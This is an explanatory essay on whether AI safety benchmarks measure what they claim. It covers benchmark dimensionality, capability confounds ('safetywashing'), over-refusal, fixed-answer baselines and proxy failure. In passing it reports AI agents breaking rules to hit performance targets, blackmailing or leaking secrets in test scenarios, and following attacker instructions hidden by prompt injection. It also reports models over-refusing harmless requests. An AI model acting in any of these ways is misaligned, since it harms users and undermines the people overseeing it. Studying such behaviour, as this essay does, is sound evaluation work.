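| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Giving true answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling requests whose harm depends on context |

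HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are nearly the same test, since abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. One scale of strictness can explain these negative correlations, so they don't rule out a single dimension. The better evidence against a single dimension is that truthfulness is almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two factors.

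*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* notes that stronger safety training can also make a model refuse harmless prompts, which may explain why refusals of harmful and harmless prompts are correlated here. But the correlation is only a tendency among these models and prompts, and it has exceptions. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two methods of hardening a model against attacks. They do equally well on HarmBench, but one left the model refusing almost every harmless prompt, while the other kept it close to the original model. Developers can evidently make a model stricter about harm without causing as much over-refusal, although many have not.

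#### Labels and scoring methods

Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors. Do-Not-Answer falls under the same factor as TruthfulQA, and AdvBench falls under the same factor as a test about health. A buyer who saw five good results for "harm refusal" could not tell from that name which factor each result belonged to.

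The third factor may partly reflect how the tests are scored. Of the eight, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored by checking the response for set phrases, such as a stock apology, so a model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarise a pattern of loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs.

A broader study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to this suspicion. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank models similarly, and benchmarks of different concepts should agree less. For safety, rankings within a concept often correlated only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such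 as answer format, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept.

Weak agreement between benchmarks does not show that any of them is flawed. Two tests of bias may disagree because they define bias differently, and both definitions may be reasonable. A publisher who replaces one bias test with another therefore cannot assume that the new score means the same thing.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. If HELM Safety's version of BBQ also mainly measures reasoning, that suite has no real measure of bias.

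### What an average does to the dimensions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a plain average of such benchmarks counts some behaviour twice and cancels other behaviour out. Hypothetical pass rates for a strict model and a permissive one show both effects.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Mean of all three | Mean without SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 90% | 45% | 75% | 67.5% |
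| Permissive | 65% | 65% | 80% | 70% | 72.5% |

The strict model wins if the publisher includes both refusal tests, and the permissive model wins if the publisher drops one. SORRY-Bench adds almost no new information here, but including it doubles the weight on refusing harmful requests, which changes the ranking. This can happen by accident, because a publisher who adds a well-known benchmark for completeness may not notice that the suite already has one that measures nearly the same thing.

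Opposite changes that cancel out in an average are harder to see. Suppose a developer makes a model much stricter, so that it gains ten points on each of the two refusal tests and loses ten on OR-Bench-Hard. The mean of all three rises by only 3.3 points, and without SORRY-Bench it doesn't change. Users would immediately notice a difference that people reading only the score would miss.

The real correlations imply a good deal of cancellation. Among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation is

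(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) ÷ 3 = −0.18

If we scale each of the three abilities to a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.46. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means refusing harmless requests, doubles this to 0.92. The average correlation rises to 0.78, and the three tests now form a coherent scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could then use 25 well-chosen items to produce a ranking of models that correlated 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79.

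But the reversed score measures strictness, so it rewards over-refusal even though it is internally consistent. The strictest model is not the safest one for a nurse with urgent questions about overdoses. The original average does count over-refusal against a model, but it combines two results that mostly move in opposite directions. Readers who care about both refusing too much and refusing too little are better off with a separate score for each.

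### Several kinds of refusal in one benchmark

A suite that tests both refusal and truthfulness was perhaps unlikely to measure one trait, but a single dataset has a better chance. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked in the HELM Safety results of 81 models for the single trait they thought most plausible, a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Four of HELM Safety's datasets might measure the tendency to refuse harmful requests, but three of them were saturated. On SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, the models passed between 92 and 94 percent of the items on average, even though Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both AI judges gave it full marks. On HarmBench, the models passed 67 percent. Most of HELM Safety's information about how models differ in refusal therefore comes from HarmBench.

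A saturated dataset, one that nearly every model passes, cannot show which model is safer, but it can still reveal a model that falls below the usual standard. The saturation finding applies only to these 81 models, and the same datasets might distinguish well between weaker models.

#### Predicting hidden results

Stewart and colleagues tested how well a statistical model could predict HarmBench results. From a table of results for 81 models on 398 items, they hid a fifth of the results, fitted the statistical model to the rest, and used it to estimate the chance of a pass in each hidden cell. They repeated this with five different splits of the data.

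The predictions were scored by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to what actually happened. A prediction of 80 percent scores 0.22 if it comes true and 1.61 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The first row below is a baseline calculated from the overall pass rate.

| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| The same 67% chance of a pass everywhere | about 0.63 |
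| One dimension (best version) | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions, items not grouped in advance | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three dimensions, one for each type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, one for each topic | 0.255 |

The three types of request are direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Using three dimensions gives a lower loss than using the best single dimension in all five splits. This also holds when every item has the same discrimination, with the loss falling from 0.330 with one dimension to 0.263 with three. A single tendency to refuse therefore does not fully explain the results.

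A single dimension still explains a lot of the results. Going from the uniform guess to one dimension removes about 0.31 of the loss. Going from one to three removes another 0.06, which raises the typical probability given to the true result from about 72 to 77 percent. A HarmBench total is thus a reasonable rough guide to how a model does on HarmBench as a whole, but a worse guide to how it does on any one type of request.

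Copyright is the main reason two dimensions predict better than one. Abilities on direct requests and on scenarios correlate at 0.785, while ability on copyright items correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorised it in training, which has little to do with recognising danger. When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better, but the gap was only 0.015. They do not claim that this smaller gap reflects two distinct traits.

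#### Equal totals and different answers

A second test compared models by developer. If refusal is a single trait, two models with the same amount of it should have the same chance of passing any given item, whichever company built them. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of estimated ability and compared the companies within each band. If pass rates on an item still differ, psychometricians call this differential item functioning.

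When the researchers matched the two companies' models on a single ability score for all of HarmBench, 13 of the 398 items behaved differently between companies. When they matched the models separately on each type of request, only one item did. With a second statistical method, the counts were 17 and two. To avoid counting chance differences, the researchers set the threshold for a difference by simulating 5,000 tables in which the companies did not differ.

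Mixing traits in one total can produce such differences. For example, one model may be strict about copyright and lax about direct requests, while another is the reverse. The two can have equal totals but respond differently to a particular copyright prompt. Comparing models with equal copyright scores removes this difference. The evidence for this explanation is only moderate, because the separate ability scores come from the same items and can hide a real difference between the companies. Two cybercrime items still stood out after the researchers matched the models by topic.

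### How firm the findings are

Both studies include far fewer models than a human exam would have test-takers, and many of the models are related. Of the 192 models in the larger study, 36 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Models from one company share data and training methods, so 134 models are not 134 independent pieces of evidence. An apparent dimension of safety may partly reflect differences between model families. Stewart and colleagues hid individual results rather than whole families, so their predictions for a model could benefit from the results of closely related models.

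Small samples also make the estimates for individual items unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28 percent of their apparent discrimination. A correction that limits extreme estimates, which they used throughout, raised this to 68 percent.

A consistent bias in either of HELM Safety's two automated judges could look like a trait of the systems being scored. In the larger study, repeated runs of the same system disagreed on a median of 25 percent of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8 percent for Do-Not-Answer. Noise like this pulls correlations towards zero and could make truthfulness look more separate from other safety measures than it is. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the separation, because TruthfulQA still correlates at 0.52 with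 Do-Not-Answer and at −0.56 with AHB, which is stronger than a test that was mostly noise would show.

The number of dimensions is still uncertain. On the larger study's eight benchmarks, one standard check indicated three factors, and another indicated two or three, depending on the variant. A third check found no closely fitting solution. When the researchers analysed individual items, two dimensions scored best on one criterion, but predictions for models left out of the fit kept improving slightly up to four dimensions, the most they tried. They regard only the finding of at least two dimensions as robust. On HarmBench, three and seven dimensions predict about equally well.

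More basically, such tests can provide evidence against a single trait but can't prove that one exists. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that two correlated abilities can produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability with two specialised ones. The correlation of 0.65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm could therefore come from a general caution that affects both, or from two tendencies that developers happen to train together. The near-absence of correlation between truthfulness and strictness is still evidence against a general safety trait across all eight benchmarks.

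Dimensions also describe how models differ from one another. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden stress in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that statistical models of such differences reveal very little about the processes inside any one individual. A safety analysis of this kind can therefore miss dangers that all models share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models gave the same result, as the analysis requires, because those items cannot distinguish between models. If every model on the market helps with a certain kind of attack, the prompt that reveals it is removed, although a regulator would want to see it first.

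### An index without a single trait

Defenders of aggregate scores can accept all of this and reply that they never claimed to measure a trait. Expected harm, for instance, adds up frauds and weapons failures without assuming a common cause, just as a household budget adds up rent and food even if the two are uncorrelated. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2015), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, defend measures whose components affect the result rather than the reverse, and note that most measurement methods, including item response theory, assume the opposite.

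A safety index can be useful even if its benchmarks fail a test of whether they measure a single dimension. A benchmark's low correlation with the others can be a reason to include it, because a benchmark that agrees perfectly with the others adds no new information.

A publisher who gives up the claim that an aggregate score measures a single trait has to defend the choice of weights instead. When all the components correlate strongly, almost any set of weights gives a similar ranking. Across the eight safety benchmarks, the average correlation is only 0.10, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights. The publisher also loses the main statistical reason for thinking that good results on the tested dangers extend to untested ones.

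Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the separate abilities, justifying the weights in any total, and checking whether a new benchmark measures something the suite lacks. The right components for a total depend on who is using it. About a quarter of the HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed concern copyright. A publishing company might want to include them in its index, since a chatbot that reproduces protected text could get the company sued. A school that wants to know whether a chatbot will help a pupil self-harm would do better to leave them out.

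## Whether a safety score reflects capability or blanket refusal

Even a benchmark that measures a single trait may measure the wrong one. A bias test made of tricky passages will rank chatbots by reading ability if that is the main way they differ. Similarly, if chatbots differ mainly in how readily they refuse, a test made only of harmful requests will rank the one that refuses most first, even if it can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

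### Two checks on what a score measures

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two checks, now standard in psychology, for whether a test measures the attribute it is meant to measure. A test passes the convergent check if its results agree with those of other tests of the same attribute, and the discriminant check if they agree less closely with tests of something else. Suppose a new refusal test ranks ten chatbots in almost the same order as both an older refusal test and an algebra exam. It passes the convergent check but fails the discriminant one, so both refusal tests may be measuring general ability.

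Tests can also agree because they share a format, so Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several attributes, each by several methods. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. For instance, a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers. Agreement between two safety tests is therefore better evidence that they measure the same thing when they use different methods.

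### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the discriminant check on a large scale. They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those results that varied most between models. This sum captured about 71 percent of the variance and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, which is 1 if the two put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

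| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

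For comparison, pairs of capability tests correlated at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS looked at least as much like a capability test as the capability tests did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and advertise this as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing". The smaller correlations in the table are less certain, because with 26 models a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with no relationship.

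A safety score can reflect capability because of how it is calculated. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. The Brier score adds a calibration error to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always says it is 60 percent sure, and another does the same at 95 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second about 0.05. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier results but only 0.20 with calibration error alone.

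Capability can also affect a safety score through the test questions. BBQ, the bias test in HELM Safety, includes questions such as who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues describe the opposite problem in a fairness test where models guess whether a person earns more than $50,000. A model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger gaps between groups and so look more biased.

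#### What later studies found

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and later studies of model behavior mostly find that safety is only weakly linked to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used rating of general quality. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's lives, covers 15 newer models. GPT-6.1-sol scores highest on capability, more than a full point above Kimi-K2.6, but barely above it on avoiding harm.

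New versions of a model are not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to reach performance targets. Across nine product families, the successor model broke rules less often in five and more often in four. The rate rose by almost 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT.

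The older pattern still holds, however. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. These findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. Scores on tests of what a model knows about right and wrong thus tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of its behaviour often don't. Ren and colleagues noticed the same difference, but warn against assuming it holds for a new benchmark without measuring.

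#### Models that are too weak to do harm

Low capability can also produce a good safety score. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) measures how often models fulfil unsafe requests. A small Mistral model fulfilled 67 percent of the requests in plain English, and GPT-4o fulfilled 30 percent. When the same requests were written as ASCII codes, the Mistral model's rate fell to zero and GPT-4o's rose to 42 percent. Most models could not understand the coded requests and often replied with nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal. The Mistral model therefore probably scored zero because it could not read the requests.

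*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "security by incompetence" for agents that appear safe because they lack the ability to do harm. This kind of safety may disappear in the next, more capable version of the model.

### Four measures of agent safety, four different winners

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model for an AI agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks:

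- R-Judge: the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent: the model acts as an agent and meets instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads, a trick called prompt injection.
- AgentHarm: a user tells the agent to carry out a harmful task with several steps.
- AgentDojo: the agent works in a simulated workplace and again meets hidden instructions.

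Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few for a useful comparison, but 18 completed the other three. R-Judge's scores include specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless, and balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmless and unsafe records. Each of the four models below came first among the 18 on one measure. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

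| Model | R-Judge specificity | R-Judge balanced accuracy | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **0.97** | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | **0.85** | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | **0.94** | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | **0.89** |

A developer who consulted only AgentHarm would choose Llama-3.1-8B, even though most of the InjecAgent attacks on it succeeded and it labelled 96 percent of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. Its AgentHarm result may not reflect good behaviour, because AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. This small model gave valid output in only 116 of 300 InjecAgent tests, which suggests that it has trouble using tools at all.

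Because these benchmarks disagree, none of them can replace another as a measure of an agent's overall safety. Wang and colleagues stress that the disagreement does not make any of them invalid, since recognising danger in a record is a different task from resisting an attack.

#### A trade-off that disappeared

R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of +0.02 across 18 models. Early in the project, when the researchers had only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which seemed to suggest that models that avoided false alarms were also more likely to do harm. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

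A correlation of −0.64 among seven models establishes little, because a rough calculation puts its 95 percent confidence interval at about −0.94 to +0.22. The result from 18 models is also imprecise. Its interval is about −0.45 to +0.48, so a moderate trade-off could still exist.

#### A convergent check that succeeded

AgentHarm rankings did agree with those from one other test, in which Wang and colleagues gave the models 50 forbidden requests under each of three known jailbreak templates. To adjust for knowledge, they removed the part of each ranking that could be predicted from the models' results on two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA, and then correlated what was left. The correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95 percent interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when they accounted for similarity between models from the same developer.

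Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that AgentHarm measures such compliance, but not that it measures safety in general. After the same adjustment, AgentHarm correlated at only +0.13 with a test of whether models avoid blackmailing people or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios.

Capability was not consistently related to safety in these results. Knowledge scores correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, though the second correlation weakened to −0.16 in an extended panel of 40 models. Models with similar knowledge scores could behave very differently. On a scale where 1 means never blackmailing or leaking, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

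Wang and colleagues report that with 18 models, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35 percent chance of detecting one of 0.4. The links they failed to find may therefore exist. They ran each model once on each benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call the whole analysis exploratory.

#### The same problem in newer models

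Li and colleagues compared twelve newer models on InjecAgent, AgentHarm, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. The four rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Grok 4.20 did worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but best on AgentDojo. The 0.10 may slightly understate the agreement, because nearly every model got a perfect score on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranked them.

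GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack in the InjecAgent sample but fell for nearly every one in AgentDojo, although both benchmarks test resistance to prompt injection. Li and colleagues suggest that these capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, but that does not explain why the same agents ignored the attacker in InjecAgent. Until someone explains the difference, neither result can represent resistance to prompt injection in general.

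### What a fixed answer would score

One useful check on a score is to calculate what a system would get if it gave the same answer to everything, which doesn't require running any models.

R-Judge is a good example, because Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, rank models by a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

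F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Let π be the share of records that really are unsafe. A program that labels everything "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its labels are correct only when the record happens to be unsafe, so its precision is π. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent.

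Yuan and colleagues published a baseline for random guessing. A coin toss has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of π, the share of records that are positive, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. A model that scores 0.57 therefore looks better than chance, but it scores lower than a program that labels every record positive without reading it. Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy had proved ten years earlier, in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by labelling everything positive.

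The problem also affects models whose answers depend on the records. o3-mini, which almost never raised a false alarm but missed many unsafe records, has an F1 of 0.702. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B, which labelled nearly everything unsafe, imply an F1 of about 0.70. Their balanced accuracies differ much more, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that gave every record the same label would score exactly 0.5. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains another advantage of balanced accuracy, which is that it doesn't depend on how many of the records are unsafe.

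#### A chatbot that refuses everything

The same formula applies to refusals. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses F1 to summarise how well models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. If half the requests are harmful, a chatbot that refuses everything scores 0.67. If three quarters are harmful, it scores 0.86. (The paper also gives the two refusal rates separately, which would expose such a chatbot at once.)

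When every request in a benchmark is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. On SORRY-Bench, for example, such a model has a fulfilment rate of zero, the best possible result. Li and colleagues found that 24 of 40 benchmarks for AI agents measure only unsafe behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses every task.

Even if a safety suite includes one test of harmless requests, a model that refuses everything may still score well. A chatbot that sent the same apology to every prompt in HELM Safety might get full marks on the three datasets of harmful or provocative requests, zero on BBQ, and 0.5 on XSTest, where about half of the prompts are harmless. Its mean would then be 0.70, higher than Mistral Large's 0.67. Without BBQ, which the publisher left out for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the mean would be about 0.88, the same as Gemini's.

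Real models are rarely this extreme, but Wang and colleagues tested whether blanket refusal could explain AgentHarm's results. They found no correlation between a model's safety on AgentHarm and how often it refused harmless prompts in XSTest. However, most of the models rarely refused these prompts, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. Claude 3 Haiku was the clear exception, refusing 60 percent of the harmless prompts and ranking second of the 18 models on AgentHarm. Blanket refusal may partly explain its rank, even if it does not explain the others'.

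Frequent refusal does not guarantee safety. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, the model Airavata refused 41 percent of harmless requests and still complied with 12 percent of harmful ones. Responses can also be safe without an explicit refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a refusal detector and a safety classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. In 92 percent of those cases, the classifier rated the response safe although it contained no explicit refusal. A benchmark that counts only refusals as safe would mark all of those responses as failures.

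Doing nothing is an agent's equivalent of giving a fixed answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some of those tasks require the agent to deny a refund, and for these the benchmark mainly checks that the booking database has not changed.

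Publishers can take the fixed answer into account by rescaling. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark of a different kind, reports how much of the distance between an uninformative answer and a perfect one each model covers:

rescaled score = (score − fixed-answer score) ÷ (perfect score − fixed-answer score)

Rescaling R-Judge's F1 would lower o3-mini's score from 0.702 to 0.04, so readers would no longer think it was good. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the models, so o3-mini would still score about the same as a model that calls nearly everything unsafe. The publisher needs a different measure to distinguish the two.

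### When capability and caution belong in the score

Capability and caution are arguably parts of safety, so they should affect the score. A chatbot that knows the correct dose of a drug is safer for patients than one that doesn't, and an agent that reads carefully is less likely to delete the wrong file. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents of this kind, but add that these systems can do more damage when people misuse them. Yu and colleagues similarly note that a safety test might rate OpenAI's GPT-5 below GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

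Whether a safety score's correlation with capability is a flaw depends on what the score is used to conclude. If a hospital wants to know how often a chatbot will give patients dangerous advice, it doesn't matter whether the good answers come from medical knowledge or from safety training. The correlation is harmless here, and a medical safety test that didn't correlate with medical knowledge would be suspicious.

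Developers are wrong to cite the score as proof of their safety work, because it might have risen just as much without that work. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would test this better than comparing different models, but Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have often dropped such controls once a benchmark became popular. The cause of a correlation across models is also unclear, because companies that can afford to train the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe.

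A safety score that is good because the model is weak is harder to defend. It may be accurate for the current model in its current use, and a buyer who never upgrades could reasonably rely on it, but a regulator could not use it to predict how the next version will behave.

A low correlation with capability proves little by itself, because random scores would have no systematic correlation either, and they would measure nothing. So a benchmark also has to pass the convergent check, as AgentHarm did with jailbreaks.

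A safety score should credit a model for refusing when the refusal prevents harm. A bank loses little if its chatbot refuses every question about explosives, including innocent ones. But refusing can also cause harm, such as when a parent asks what to do about a child who has just swallowed bleach.

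## What happened when public services were run by targets

A measure that represents a service well when it is designed can stop doing so once managers work towards it. The most complete evidence of how this happens comes from the English National Health Service (NHS), and it is also the best reason to think that targets can work. Between 2001 and 2005, an NHS chief executive could lose their job over a poor published rating.

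### How a proxy fails

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi began paying for dead rats because they feared an outbreak of plague. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead and opened the offer to all residents. Thousands of tails arrived. Then people noticed live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps spared so that they would breed. Some residents also set up rat farms. When the government ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the city's rat population surged.

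John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, use this case to introduce a general theory of proxy failure. In their terms, the colonial government was a regulator whose goal was fewer rats. It could not count the rats in the sewers, so it rewarded agents (the residents) according to a proxy (the number of tails). Proxy failure occurs when the link between the proxy and the goal weakens.

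Pressure towards proxy failure arises when agents gain or lose something depending on the proxy, and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. Killing a wild rat produced a tail and left one fewer rat, while farming produced more of both. Blocking drains might have reduced the number of rats without producing any tails. Paying for tails gave residents a reason to farm rats but not to block drains. John and colleagues add that actions that raise only the proxy often seem easier than those that also serve the goal.

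This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a ministry dismisses the hospital managers with the worst figures every year and knows nothing else about them. Managers who have always neglected whatever isn't measured will tend to keep their jobs. After some years they will run most of the hospitals, even if no manager has changed how they work.

Goodhart's law describes the same problem. In its original wording, any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell, who devised the convergent and discriminant checks with Fiske, made a similar claim about social statistics such as test scores. Campbell's law adds that the pressure also corrupts the activity being measured. When teachers drill pupils for a test, the scores become less informative and the lessons may get worse.

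This pressure does not always end in failure. Some proxies are hard to raise without serving the goal, and some regulators are themselves under pressure to replace bad proxies. A company that rewards its staff for worthless figures will lose money, so it has a reason to find better ones. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longest where regulators face few such constraints, as in some public institutions. The Soviet Union seems to have been such a case. Bevan and Hood note that the bodies supervising Soviet factories also had a stake in the factories' production figures, so they deliberately overlooked gaming or even encouraged it.

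### Paying for one of two tasks

The theory of proxy failure does not predict how much a target will harm the work that nobody measures. An economic model gives an extreme answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful he is. The builder spends m hours on the measured task and u hours on the unmeasured one, and his pay is

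pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured result

In the model, an hour of either task is equally tiring, and the builder is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus.

1. If the bonus rate is zero, the builder gains nothing by favouring one task. He works his usual hours and is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks.
2. If the bonus rate is above zero, moving an hour from care to speed costs him nothing and raises his pay. He keeps moving hours until u is zero.
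3. If a job done without any care is worthless, the homeowner now gets nothing of value, however small the bonus.

Suppose a job is worth m × u, where m is the hours the builder spends on speed and u is the hours he spends on the other task. On a fixed wage he works eight hours, split evenly, and the job is worth 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus for speed he works ten hours, all of them on speed, and the job is worth 10 × 0 = 0. The homeowner's best choice is to pay no bonus, even though speed can be measured and the builder responds eagerly to money.

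Few real jobs are this extreme, because most people do some unmeasured work out of habit or conscience. Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a case in which workers do some unmeasured work without being paid extra for it. If we ignore the cost of making a worker's pay uncertain, their result comes to this:

best bonus for an extra measured hour = value of that hour − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

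If an extra hour of measured work is worth £30 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth £40 an hour, the best bonus is £10. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is −£10, so even a small positive bonus does harm. But if doing more of the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, the best bonus is more than £30.

The case for a hospital target therefore depends on whether the measured work crowds out other care. An emergency department that shortens its queue by hiring nurses may treat its patients better as well as sooner, but taking nurses from the wards to shorten the queue may make care on the wards worse.

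### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming that were common in the Soviet economy. One was the ratchet effect, which arises when planners base next year's target on this year's result. Managers who expect to keep their jobs have a reason to hold back, because a very good year will make the next target harder to meet. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise Soviet director fulfilled 105 percent of the plan but never 125 percent.

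A threshold effect arises when every organization has the same target. Those below it have to improve, but those above it can let their performance slip. Suppose nobody may wait more than nine months for an operation. A hospital that treats nearly everyone within a month but leaves three patients for ten months fails, while one that makes everybody wait eight months passes. Planners can soften this effect by setting each hospital a target based on its own past results, but that brings back the ratchet effect, in which hospitals hold back because doing better would raise their next target.

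Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of important things the target doesn't measure. Soviet factories, for example, neglected quality for decades to meet their targets. Another example is the English hospital where eye patients lost their sight after their follow-up visits were delayed.

*Gaming in targetworld* (Hood, 2006), which draws on documents and interviews with senior officials, reports all three kinds of gaming in Britain after Tony Blair's government introduced targets across public services in 1998. In health care, the evidence is strongest for output distortion. For ratchet effects, Bevan and Hood rely mainly on a study of hospitals' cost targets in the 1990s.

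Patients can also be harmed even when nobody games the targets. Bevan and Hood class the Bristol Royal Infirmary as an honest trier because it did not try to hide the death rate in its children's heart surgery, though it did not draw attention to it either.

### How the star ratings worked

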